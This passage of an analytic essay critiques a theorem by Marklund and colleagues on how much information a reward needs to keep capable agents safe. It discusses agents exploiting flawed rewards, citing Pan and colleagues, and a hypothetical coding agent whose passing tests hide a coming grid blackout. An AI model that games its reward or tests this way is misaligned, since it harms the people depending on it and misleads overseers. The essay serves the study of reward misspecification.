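Here I is the number of bits of information the written reward contains about what the designer wants. ε is slightly above the average value an agent would achieve with an unrelated reward. K is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. If p is small, the designer needs to list many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

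For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which is more information than any designer could supply. They conclude that developers must either limit such an agent's capabilities or keep updating its objective.

The proof is valid, but the size of the requirement depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose V is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million. K is then about 4 bits, and the requirement is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. For K to reach a terabyte, ε would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. It could be that small if nearly every detail of an outcome had to be correct for the outcome to be safe. But a power grid can run safely in countless ways, and picking out one of them takes much less information than describing it in full.

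The weakest premise is that outcomes are unrelated. A person who knows that one blackout is bad knows that others are bad too, and reward models can learn from examples because human preferences have this kind of pattern. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of equally good outcomes. They argue that p would stay just as small, assuming that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. That assumption is doubtful for broad groups. An agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact sequence of events but a very good chance of producing some year without a blackout. If p is close to 1 for such a group, the requirement shrinks to a few bits. The difficulty remains for harms that resemble nothing in the designer's examples, such as the lava in *Inverse Reward Design*.

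The premise about capability has more support. Pan and colleagues found flawed rewards that did little harm until agents became capable enough to exploit them. But today's agents do not find the best possible policy. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their theorem applies to such systems. The theorem covers only rewards for outcomes, so it does not apply to a rule that forbids an action whatever its consequences.

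Both of their remedies have limits. They prove that, under mild conditions, optimising some reward to a limited degree will improve on the starting point, even if the reward contains very little information. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model is one way to limit optimisation, but the proof does not establish how much drift is safe. Updating the objective lets a designer correct harms as they appear, but only if someone notices them in time, and the grid operator would have seen passing tests and fewer outages until the blackout.
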